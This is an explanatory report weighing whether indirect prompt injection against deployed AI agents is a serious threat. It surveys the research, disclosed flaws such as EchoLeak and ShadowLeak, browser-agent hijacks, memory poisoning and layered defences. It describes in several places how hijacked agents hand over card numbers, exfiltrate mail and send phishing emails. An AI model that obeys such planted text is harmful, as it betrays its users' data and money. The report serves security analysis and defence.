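# Are attacks on deployed AI agents a serious practical problem or a research curiosity?

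## What an attack on an AI agent is, and what is disputed

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, send messages, run code or make payments. People use agents to compare products, sort email, fill in forms and write software. Most of these tasks require the agent to read material that strangers wrote, which gives those strangers a way to influence what it does. In an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, to try to make it do something its user did not ask for. NIST, the US standards institute, also calls such attacks "agent hijacking" when they cause an agent to take harmful actions.

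Both sides agree that these attacks can work, but they disagree about how much the attacks matter outside the laboratory. Some researchers call them trivial to carry out and already dangerous. Others think the danger is overstated, because few agents are exposed, because an attack costs more than it returns, or because the companies that run the agents block it.

### Instructions and data in one text

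The software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter before settling on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: a language model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In each round of the loop, the model requests an action, such as opening a page, and the software around the model carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model reaches a stopping point. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page the agent has just opened therefore all sit in the same input, which engineers call the context.

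Nothing in that context reliably separates instructions from text the model is only meant to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a username and a carelessly written website runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the earlier ones, regardless of who wrote them. Developers can mark some passages as data, or train a model to give some instructions priority, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions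 from data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

The comparison also overstates the attacker's power, because a vulnerable database runs an injected command every time, while a language model follows an injected instruction only sometimes, depending on its training, the wording and the rest of the context. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes early attacks as simple as a direct order edited into a Wikipedia article, which models not trained to resist them often followed. As later models got better at resisting such orders, attackers turned to the kind of plausible stories that fool office workers. OpenAI therefore likens an agent to a customer-service employee whom some callers will deceive, and whose employer caps the refunds each employee can give. David C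 calls an agent an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Both images lead to similar advice, which is to limit what a deceived agent can do.

### Direct and indirect injection

In the earliest examples, the attacker typed straight into the application. Riley Goodside showed in September 2022 that a translation program built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would follow instructions in the passage instead of translating it, even when the developer's instructions warned of such tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September and hoped for some equivalent of the parameterised query, but by the following April he considered that extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available. He popularised the term but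 did not coin it, and later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May 2022. Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

This is direct prompt injection, in which the person using the application writes the hostile text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for cases where a third party writes the text and leaves it where the application will fetch it. One target was the Bing chat assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. Text that human visitors to a web page couldn't see could steer the assistant when it read the page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the employer's screening software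 to approve the application.

The change of author matters for security. A direct attacker needs access to the application and is often only misusing a tool he already has, while an indirect attacker can publish a page or send an email without any access to the agent, and usually harms someone else. Greshake and colleagues also noted that the technique takes less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning systems, which they thought might give criminals a practical reason to use it.

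### One attack from request to loss

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, built a shopping trap that illustrates the sequence. A user asks a web agent to buy something, in their test an imaginary German refrigerator. The agent searches the web and opens a Reddit post about the product. The attacker wrote the post, which directs the agent to another website to complete the request. That website looks like a manufacturer's page, with specifications and a privacy notice, and has a form for card details with text urging the visitor to fill it in. The agent, which holds the user's card number for such purchases, completes and submits the form.

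The agent served a purpose its user had not chosen. It did so with abilities the user had given it, so nobody had to break into the user's computer or guess a password.

Security engineers analyse such a chain as a source and a sink, and OpenAI applies the same pair to agents. The source is the route by which an attacker influences the agent, here the Reddit post and then the website it leads to. The sink is the capability that turns influence into harm, here submitting a form while holding a card number. Other sinks include sending an email, running a downloaded file and even opening a link, since a web address can carry stolen data.

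An attacker needs both a source, such as a web page the agent reads, and a sink, such as the agent's ability to send private data. An agent that can only summarise what it reads, with no private data and no means of sending any, can't be used to steal card details, even if it reads a poisoned page. A distorted summary can still mislead the person who relies on it, and Greshake and colleagues counted this among the threats. If an agent holds card details but reads only its owner's own files, a stranger has few ways to attack it. Useful agents tend to have both a source and a sink. A shopping agent, for example, has to read strangers' pages and pay for things.

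### What a success rate measures

Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted under stated conditions. The rate depends heavily on those conditions. For example, OpenAI describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, in which an email disguised as a follow-up to a staff meeting steered the assistant towards sending an employee's name and address to an outside site. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one request, in which the user asked for thorough research on the day's emails and told the assistant to check every source on the new-employee process. That request led the assistant almost directly to the malicious email. The figure does not show how often the attack would work on someone who asked only whether any meetings had moved.

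A model's measured vulnerability depends as much on the choice of attack as on the choice of request. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested two automated attack tools on the same small model and the same 560 tasks. One tool hijacked 68.75% of the tasks and the other 33.39%, so neither figure alone measures how vulnerable that model is.

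The researchers then trained agents to resist attacks. On AgentDojo, a public test bed of everyday agent tasks, off-the-shelf attacks now succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on average. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence, succeeded on up to 10% of a set of 40 tasks after around 250 rewrites. The researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model on them. A vendor and a critic could each quote an accurate figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because they measure different attacks on differently chosen tasks.

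A success rate also leaves out exposure, meaning how often hostile text reaches an agent in ordinary use. It covers only cases where the text has already reached the agent.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence in this dispute comes in four grades, and much of the confusion comes from treating one as another.

A *demonstration* is an attack that researchers carry out in a test, with no real victim. The refrigerator trap is an example. Li and colleagues chose an obscure invented product so that real shoppers would not stumble on their posts, and they did not save anything entered in the form.

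A *disclosed vulnerability* is a weakness in a shipped product that someone has reported to its maker and that criminals are not known to have exploited. The ChatGPT email attack is an example.

A *planted payload* is a set of attack instructions found on real pages, in real messages or in software packages, with no known victim. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found such payloads on websites, in hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

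A *confirmed compromise* is a case in which an outsider's attack on or through an agent demonstrably affected a real person or organisation, regardless of how bad the effect was. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers quickly got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The bot barely counts as an agent, since it could only post replies, and the harm to the startup was embarrassment. The case still qualifies because outsiders carried out the attack and it affected a real organisation.

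One grade does not imply the next. A demonstration may depend on a set-up that no product has, or on an agent whose maker has since changed it. In the refrigerator case, the researchers made their posts easy to find by picking a product nobody else wrote about. A criminal targeting ordinary shoppers would have to compete with all the other pages about ordinary refrigerators. A maker may fix a disclosed vulnerability before any criminal learns of it. Planted text may never reach an agent, or may reach one that ignores it or lacks the necessary sink. Some planted text is not an attack on users. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found many website owners using it to keep data-collecting bots away.

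A lack of confirmed compromises also does not prove that none have happened. An agent acts with its user's permissions, so a payment it made under an attacker's influence may look like any other payment in the records. How much weight to give this possibility is a matter of judgement, and a claim that rests only on undetected theft cannot be checked.

### Where the subject stops

This report concerns attacks on agents by outsiders. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested public comment on agent security in the Federal Register of 8 January 2026. It set aside flaws that agents share with all software, such as faulty login checks, and divided the remaining risks by origin. One is hostile data that an agent encounters while working, as in indirect prompt injection. Another is a model that someone corrupted earlier, for instance by tampering with its training data. NIST also lists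 models that take harmful actions without any attacker's involvement.

An agent that breaks into a computer system on its own initiative belongs to that last group. Such a break-in may do more damage than any hijacked shopping assistant, but it is evidence of how models behave, not of whether outsiders can take control of them or profit from doing so. People who misuse their own agents, for example to post spam, are also outside the subject.

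### Four questions inside one dispute

"Are these attacks a serious problem?" is really several questions, and people who answer it differently are often answering different ones. A rough sum shows how they fit together. Suppose a planted text reaches N agents, a share s of them does what the attacker wants, each success is worth v on average, and the whole effort costs c. The attack makes money only if

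N × s × v > c.

Some attackers are evidently trying to exploit AI agents. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to do this, though developing a tool is not the same as stealing with it. Not every attacker calculates whether an attack will be profitable, and the people who hijacked the recruitment bot earned nothing.

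*Are there enough worthwhile targets?* This question concerns N in the sum, and partly v. An agent is a worthwhile target only if it reads text written by strangers and can reach something valuable.

*Is an attack profitable?* Publishing a malicious page is cheap, but getting agents to visit it, rewriting it when it stops working and turning a stolen card number into money all add to the cost. A criminal will compare the profit with what they could make from ordinary phishing of people.

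*Do protections hold?* OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because of the model's safety training, while David C warns that no product can stop prompt injection altogether. They can both be right, because a defence may lower s a great deal without bringing it to zero. Whether that is enough depends on the other terms in the sum.

The phrase "low uptake" recurs in arguments that the danger is overstated. It can mean that few people use agents with valuable access or that few criminals use the attack, and these claims need different evidence. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write for the AI search company Perplexity that its agent systems serve millions of users and thousands of enterprises. That counts against low uptake among users, but it isn't evidence about how many criminals use the attack.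 The company is also describing its own product, and the total doesn't show how many of those users have connected a payment card or a mailbox.

The two meanings also support different forecasts. If attacks are rare because few agents have valuable access, that protection weakens as people adopt more of them, and the low number of attacks today is weak evidence about next year. If criminals can already reach plenty of such agents and still prefer other methods, something else is holding them back, perhaps poor returns or effective defences, and attacks need not rise in step with adoption.

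## The case that the danger is already serious

Li and colleagues, who built the refrigerator trap at Columbia University and the University of Maryland, wrote in February 2025 that agents that can reach the web "already pose a massive danger to their users". Their main reason is that an attack requires so little. They attacked agents that companies had already released, without knowing how those agents worked inside. They wrote the hostile text by hand and used none of the mathematical methods that researchers often use to find text that defeats a language model. They argue that anyone could do the same. An attacker could also fill popular forums with posts containing such text and wait for agents to come across them.

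### From a trusted site to a malicious one

The refrigerator trap is one example of a four-step attack. The agent goes from a trusted site such as Google or Reddit to the attacker's post, then to the attacker's own website, where it finds instructions to do the harm. Reddit is less likely to remove the post because the post itself contains no harmful instructions. Li and colleagues believe that going through Reddit first also makes the agent less likely to refuse the instructions on the attacker's website.

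The researchers measured success on Computer Use, an agent that Anthropic had released in October 2024, and counted each trial from when the agent encountered the attacker's post. In the refrigerator test, the agent gave the malicious site the user's card number and address in all 10 trials. In another test, the agent was looking for a VPN, a program that encrypts a computer's internet traffic. The researchers deliberately made the website look suspicious to see whether that would deter the agent, but it downloaded and ran the site's file in all 10 trials. In the phishing test, the website told the agent to email a contact, such as the user's mother, from the user's own account and ask for money or card details. The researchers tried each version five times, and the agent sent all ten emails. A plea from a relative's real address is more convincing than ordinary phishing, and each hijacked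 account gives the attacker more contacts to deceive.

When the researchers left Reddit out and gave the agent the link to the malicious site directly, it did not hand over the data in any of 10 trials. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on the trust agents place in established platforms. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because removing the Reddit post also removed the instruction written in it. They found that posts that simply told the agent to go to the site worked best, so the instruction may have mattered more than Reddit's reputation. Putting the same words on an unknown website would have separated the two explanations. The failed attempts do show that the agent wasn't giving card details to every page with a form.

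The researchers also tested agents that help scientists search the literature. They placed one malicious document in an artificial collection of more than 10,000, and an agent called PaperQA retrieved it in all 100 trials. Each query was for the best method, and the document was presented as offering it. An attacker who can add to a collection may therefore need only one document, worded to match what people search for.

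Li and colleagues expect some obvious defences to fail, such as a filter that inspects only what an agent sends. It can't distinguish a theft from a purchase, because a shopping agent should enter a card number on a genuine shop's website. They also warn that MultiOn, another web agent they attacked, could keep card details in a long-term memory that its users couldn't inspect. A card supplied for one purchase might then be at risk during an unrelated task weeks later.

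### What ten out of ten can support

Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. An attack that works 74% of the time would still succeed in all ten trials about once in twenty series (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the results show that these attacks usually worked on this agent but could still fail fairly often. Likewise, the ten failures with the direct link are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Even so, the difference between ten successes out of ten and none out of ten is far too large to be luck. The card trials all used the same post, so they measure only how reliably one text worked on one product.

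A larger limitation is that the researchers themselves supplied some of what the attacks needed. They put the card details in the agent's standing instructions. For the phishing test, they assumed that the user's email password was there too, because Computer Use did not let people log in to Gmail beforehand. A real victim would have had to give the agent a password in the same way, and few people are likely to have done so. MultiOn was a more realistic target because it was a Chrome extension that could use the mailbox its owner was already logged in to. But its maker had disabled the service by the time the researchers began recording success rates, and they report their earlier successes against it without counts.

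Li and colleagues mostly tested the stages one at a time, and their published rates leave out the first stage, in which an agent has to find the post among everything else on the web. The invented refrigerator made that stage easy. In the rough calculation given earlier, N × s × v > c, the trials estimate s for agents that have already found the post, but not N, the number of agents that would find it. Li and colleagues therefore did not test the claim that attacks would work at scale.

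They call the attacks "trivial to implement", yet they close by asking for automated testing tools because "attacking agents is currently time consuming". The two remarks are mostly compatible. Writing one post takes minutes, but preparing the refrigerator attack also involved registering a domain, building a plausible product website, getting it into Google's index, setting up a dedicated Reddit community and comparing several versions of the post. None of this needs a specialist, and practised fraudsters already do most of it. But it takes time, and an attacker may have to repeat some of it whenever a vendor changes the agent.

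These results are now dated. MultiOn's maker renamed itself Please and describes itself as a new consumer AI company. Anthropic has since released an extension, called Claude in Chrome or Claude for Chrome, that puts an agent in people's own browsers, and the 2025 percentages can't be applied to it. The design of the attack remains relevant, but the case for present danger now relies more on weaknesses that other researchers have found in products with many more users.

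### EchoLeak and the single email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, and it can search a company's mail and files. In January 2025 the security startup Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak company data by sending an employee one email. Aim named the weakness EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. When Copilot later retrieved the email as background for an answer, it followed instructions contained in the email, picked out sensitive information from its context and put that information in a web request that reached the attacker.

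Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything in it. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's (2025) technical account for Aim, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Copilot retrieves the email only when the employee asks a question to which it seems relevant. An ordinary question about office procedures could be enough. The attacker needed only an email address and a user who used the product normally, a much lower threshold than in the refrigerator attack.

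Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak criminally. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, and Aim knew of no victims either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores reflect how bad an attack could be and how easily someone could carry it out, not how often anyone has done so.

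EchoLeak is good evidence that the danger is serious, though the attack was hard to develop. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that his team spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot, and the finished attack combined several weaknesses to get past Microsoft's protections. Few ordinary fraudsters would put in that much work, but a spy agency or an extortion gang might if the method worked on many companies. Microsoft then took five months to fix the vulnerability. It tried in April but found further problems in May.

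Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, and its accounts of who was exposed differ slightly. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no setting under an administrator's control could have prevented the attack. According to Aim Labs' question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, companies could configure Copilot to ignore email from outside. If so, the exposure came from the default settings, which most companies probably had. Gruss said he "would be terrified" if he were in charge of a company deploying agents. He also said most organisations were still only experimenting with them, which limited how much an attacker could have stolen in mid-2025.

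EchoLeak worried Simon Willison because there was little new in it. On the day it was disclosed, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the underlying pattern the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and has some way of sending data out. In the terms introduced earlier, the hostile text is the source, and the private data and the way out together form the sink. A product can have all three features without a programming mistake in the usual sense. A company may add the missing one whenever it connects an assistant to another mailbox or web service.

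ShadowLeak, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, had the same three ingredients. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could send an email with invisible text that, once the user set the agent to work on the inbox, made it collect private details and send them to the attacker's web address. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there are no publicly known victims. But an attack could have gone unnoticed, because the data would have left from OpenAI's own servers, and neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring would necessarily have recorded it.

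### Agents inside the browser

A web browser normally keeps websites apart, so that code on one page can't read the user's mail in another tab. An agent that can read any open page and act in any logged-in account crosses those boundaries in normal use. AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, a newsletter article, claims without reservation that researchers have broken every such product they have tested. The evidence for the flaws described here comes from researchers' tests, and there is no publicly known criminal use. The flaws differ greatly in what an attacker would need to exploit them.

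Some attacks required only a web page or a link. In October 2025 the security company LayerX disclosed CometJacking, in which a link carried instructions to the assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet. Once someone opened the link, the assistant could send out data from their connected accounts without any visible sign. Perplexity at first classified the report as having no security impact. A flaw in Claude's Chrome extension required even less from the user. Researchers at Koi found that a malicious website could pass instructions to the extension as soon as someone visited, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. Anthropic patched the flaw earlier this year. At the time, the Chrome Web Store listed more than 3 million users for the extension, and AI Central later counted over 7 million downloads. These figures show roughly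 how many people one flaw can expose, but not how many would have visited a malicious page or had anything valuable within Claude's reach.

In August 2026 the security company Zenity attacked five browser agents on stage at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. It used calendar invitations, emails and social media posts, which anyone can send or publish, and the victim only had to let the agent process them. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* describes an invitation that took over a whole PC through Comet in about five seconds. Zenity also made OpenAI's Atlas browser publish a user's private code and Claude's extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge. Li and colleagues had made Computer Use send phishing emails eighteen months earlier, but they had to put a password in the agent's instructions. Zenity didn't need to, because Claude's extension runs in a browser where the user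 is already logged in.

Stage demonstrations show that an attack is possible but don't measure how often it fails. Results also differed across the five products. Zenity could not get Google's Gemini in Chrome to tamper with files on the user's computer and struggled even to make it visit a malicious address, although it did make Gemini delete rented cloud servers. Google patched everything Zenity reported, and Perplexity fixed the flaw behind the PC takeover. For other findings, the companies besides Google replied that they couldn't reproduce them, had seen them before or didn't think them worth fixing. OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring Atlas, which researchers had also successfully attacked.

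### The disclosures of July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, concluded that four pieces of research from about ten days in July all revealed the same underlying flaw. Some of them support the case more strongly than others.

Some attacks target an agent's memory. An attacker sends an email containing false instructions, and an agent that reads it stores them and applies them in later work, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026). The attacker needs an email address, and the user must have an agent that reads mail and keeps a memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported a similar threat from web pages, which the security company Forcepoint described in August. Hidden text on a page becomes a lasting "fact" that the agent relies on in unrelated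 tasks weeks later. That delay would make it hard for a victim to trace the damage to the page or message that caused it.

The most technically detailed disclosure concerned Claude for Chrome, where an attacker had to meet considerably more conditions. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a mouse click to start one of nine tasks built into Claude's extension, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The attack works only if the user has already installed the hostile extension and that extension can run code on Anthropic's claude.ai site. The user must also click to approve the task, unless they have switched on the "Act without asking" mode. Manifold scored the severity at 7.7 with the approval step and 9.6 without it.

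The attacker could choose among the nine tasks but could not write his own. Manifold showed that a forged click would start Claude working on the user's mail, but not that an attacker could obtain the mail. The flaw was also in the ordinary software around the model and appeared whichever Claude model the user selected, so it is little evidence of whether models can resist hostile text. Anthropic's response is more troubling than the flaw. Manifold reported the problem on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because an earlier one already covered it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) examined the current version's code and confirmed that there was still no patch on 14 July.

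That earlier report described ClaudeBleed, which LayerX had disclosed in May. ClaudeBleed also needed a hostile extension, but it let the attacker use Claude more freely. LayerX's test extension asked for no permissions when installed, so a careful user would have seen nothing alarming. It could still get Claude to find a file in Google Drive, share it with an outsider and delete the evidence. AI Central reports that the researchers got around Anthropic's first patch within three hours.

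A sceptic could object that hostile extensions are an old problem and that anyone who installs one is already in trouble. This objection has some force against the forged click but much less against ClaudeBleed, where an extension with no permissions of its own used Claude's. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that hostile extensions could still manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. That attack also requires the victim to have the extension installed.

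The other July findings support Li and colleagues' case less directly. Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than ten malicious training examples could make a model write insecure code while appearing to work normally. An attacker would have to get those examples into the training material, and the victim would then have to use the code. The company PromptArmor found that connectors, the add-ons that link an assistant to outside services, often gain new functions after the user has approved them, without further action by the user. Someone would still have to misuse the new functions. In its summary, Vedomosti presents both findings as risks that researchers had identified and mentions no thefts.

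### What the security agencies advise

Government security agencies, which have no protection products to sell, agree with part of this case. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told developers to assume that a successful prompt injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. He suggested that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that can't tolerate the risk remaining after all precautions. He based his warning on the history of SQL injection, which security researchers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few owners had dealt with the weakness. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of break-ins.

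David C fears "a similar wave of breaches" if developers now build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. He bases this forecast on an earlier, similar situation and does not claim that the new wave has begun. He also notes that an attacker will probably fail several times while refining an attack, and that a watchful operator might notice the failed attempts.

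On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out many of the uses for which companies sell agents, such as reading a manager's mailbox or paying suppliers.

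The agencies give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a phishing email written for a mail-reading agent gets it to download malicious software. In the second, an attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The attack takes longer to discover because a trusted agent took the actions, so the records look legitimate. The agencies' caution is also partly about risks that involve no attacker, such as agents that pursue their goals in unintended ways or fail because their parts interact badly.

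The agencies recommend precautions in proportion to what could go wrong, so they do not need to know how often it has. They also do not want organisations to give up agents. When the Australian Signals Directorate repeated the warning about prompt injection on 24 July, it encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their own security.

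## The case that the danger is overstated or still ahead

The security agencies base their caution on what a hijacked agent could do. Others look at what most agents can do today and what attackers have actually done, and they worry less. Some of them know the attacks well. Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a public contest that collected more than 600,000 attempts to subvert language models, and he has published research with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on breaking defences. In his late 2025 essay *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he told companies that such attacks would not concern them in "99% of cases".

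### Most agents have little worth stealing

Schulhoff reaches that figure by going through the systems companies usually deploy. A chatbot without tools can embarrass its owner, but anyone who wants hate speech or bomb instructions from it could try a public model instead. He thinks a chatbot that looks things up in a company database is safe if the company has set the permissions on its data properly. An agent that runs code is safe in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, if it can't reach outside data. He worries about an assistant that both reads and sends email, because a stranger's message could get it to forward the inbox. In the terms used earlier, he thinks most deployed systems lack either a source or a sink.

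Forcepoint, a security vendor, makes much the same distinction. Its researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, rate a browser assistant as low-risk if it can only summarise, but consider an agent that can send emails, run commands or process payments a high-impact target.

The 99% is Schulhoff's impression, and he cites no survey. It is also a share of deployments, which doesn't measure potential damage. A company could run ninety-nine harmless chatbots and one agent that reads the finance director's mail, and that agent would matter more than the rest combined. EchoLeak is a problem for his argument too. Copilot was looking up material the employee was allowed to see, so correct permissions would not have prevented the leak. A retrieval system therefore needs controls on what data leaves it as well as on who can read what.

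Schulhoff sells AI security courses and test attacks on clients' systems, and his essay recommends hiring or training an expert. Most of the products he tells companies not to buy are other people's. But telling most companies that they don't have the problem is unlikely to help him sell training.

### What the platforms block and contain

The companies that run agents also argue that the danger is limited because an attack has to get through several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the company's own protections. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. It also uses automated monitors to look for attacks, and can update them faster than it can retrain a model. ChatGPT asks the user to approve certain links before opening them, and its agent pauses before a purchase. On a sensitive site such as a bank's, the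 agent works only while the user keeps the tab open and watches. Users can also run the agent logged out when a task doesn't require their accounts, which leaves an attacker much less to steal.

Combining layers can stop many more attacks, but it helps less when the same attack can get past several of them. Three independent layers that each let through one attack in ten would together let through only one in a thousand. These layers aren't independent. OpenAI's monitors are AI systems too, so text that deceives the main model may also deceive them. A user who has approved a dozen harmless requests is also likely to approve the next one without reading it.

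OpenAI says that its testers are discovering new attack strategies internally before they appear in the wild, and Google says it can neutralise threats before they affect users. Both companies are describing their own products, and OpenAI can compare its discoveries only with the outside attacks it knows about. Neither company claims to have solved the problem. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can solve and move on from.

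Schulhoff has much less faith in the protections. He says that guardrails, the separate models that many vendors sell to screen an AI system's inputs and outputs, fail against determined attackers, and that contestants in his live challenges kept trying until they got past them. He also says that researchers reported a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser and the company announced a patch, but the flaw remained. He and OpenAI are both fairly calm about the present, but their reasons don't support each other. He doesn't expect the protections to hold once agents gain more valuable powers.

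Containment can work even when the model is fooled. Li and colleagues recommend restricting agents to lists of trusted sites and requiring the user's permission to visit a new domain or download a file. Their refrigerator trap would probably have passed the trusted-site check, since most lists would include Reddit. The permission requirement would have interrupted it when the agent moved on to the unknown shop. Whether that protected the card number would depend on whether the user, who had asked for a refrigerator, approved a request to open what looked like the manufacturer's website.

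### Is prompt injection a vulnerability at all?

Joseph Thacker, who earns bounties by reporting flaws to software companies, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025) that injected text is usually only a delivery mechanism. He estimates that about 95% of the time the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after reading that text.

He illustrates this with an assistant that reads its user's email. A hostile message can make it leak a summary of the inbox in three ways. The assistant might display an image whose web address contains the summary, which the browser sends to the attacker when it loads the image. It might also email the summary to the attacker, or open a web page whose address contains it. The developer can prevent these leaks without a model that recognises hostile text, by loading images only from trusted sites, making the user approve outgoing mail,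 and letting the assistant open only addresses that the user supplied.

Schulhoff likewise says that most of the prompt injection flaws he sees come from poor ordinary security, such as running untrusted code outside a sandbox or giving access to too much data. *AI Agent Traps*, Arslan's September 2026 analysis of 20 incidents for the commercial research firm AIMultiple, concludes that most critical breaches now come mainly from causes other than prompt injection. That result depends on how the incidents are classified. Arslan's scheme separates "content injection" from "behavioral control", but an incident in which planted text makes an agent send money could plausibly go in either category.

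Thacker treats the other 5% as exceptions. His example is an agent that reviews security logs and raises alarms. An intruder who can write into those logs may get it to ignore the intrusion. The developer has no outgoing message to block, because the harm is the agent's wrong judgement. A person could check every entry, but then the agent would be pointless. David C's CV-screening software has the same weakness, as would any agent whose job is to make decisions based on what strangers write.

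Miessler (2025) answered his friend Thacker within days in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*. He compares an AI application to the Pope, arguing that being close to thousands of strangers is a vulnerability even if the Pope's work requires it and his guards accept the risk. He adds that everyone calls SQL injection a vulnerability, and that prompt injection rests on the same confusion of commands with data. He thinks the label "vulnerability" matters in practice because engineers who treat the confusion as unavoidable may stop looking for designs that avoid it, such as some way of signing genuine instructions.

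Miessler and Thacker agree on nearly all the facts. Miessler accepts that someone claiming a bounty may have to show a specific attack and its effect. That addresses most of Thacker's practical complaint, that companies cost him and his friends money by rejecting separate flaws as duplicates because every report mentions prompt injection. Thacker accepts that developers may never eliminate injection itself. His argument is more useful to a developer deciding what to fix this week, but Miessler is right that some risk remains after the fixes.

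Thacker's argument shows that developers could prevent much of the harm, but not that the harm is small. His three leaks are based on flaws he had found himself, and somebody has to find and fix each one in each product. The fixes also make agents less useful. For example, an assistant that asks before sending every email leaves part of the work to its user.

### Three objections that Li and colleagues answer

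Li and colleagues respond to the objection that the weakness belongs to language models in general, so agents deserve no special alarm. They answer that memory and databases make private data easier to reach, and that an agent can act on what it reads, for example by sending phishing emails or moving money. This reply succeeds, because text that makes a chatbot say something foolish can make an agent spend its user's savings. However, they add that databases and memory also allow strong defences, such as access controls, that a model on its own can't have. This point supports Thacker's argument as much as theirs.

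A second objection is that people fall for phishing too, and still find email worth having. Li and colleagues reply that most people would easily recognise the attacks that reliably fooled their agents, and that criminals could automate such attacks at scale. They report no trial with human subjects, so their claim about people is an assumption, though a fair one for the download site they deliberately made look suspicious.

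Their point about scale is stronger, but scale also helps the defenders. Many users run the same model, so a text that deceives one agent will often deceive others, but the maker can also retrain that model for all of them at once, which no employer can do with its staff. The reply also doesn't fully answer the objection, because people accept some fraud in return for a useful tool. Evidence that agents are more gullible than people affects how much fraud to expect, but it doesn't settle how much is too much. OpenAI similarly compares the threat to web scams and the computer viruses of the early 2000s, suggesting that people can learn to use agents safely despite it.

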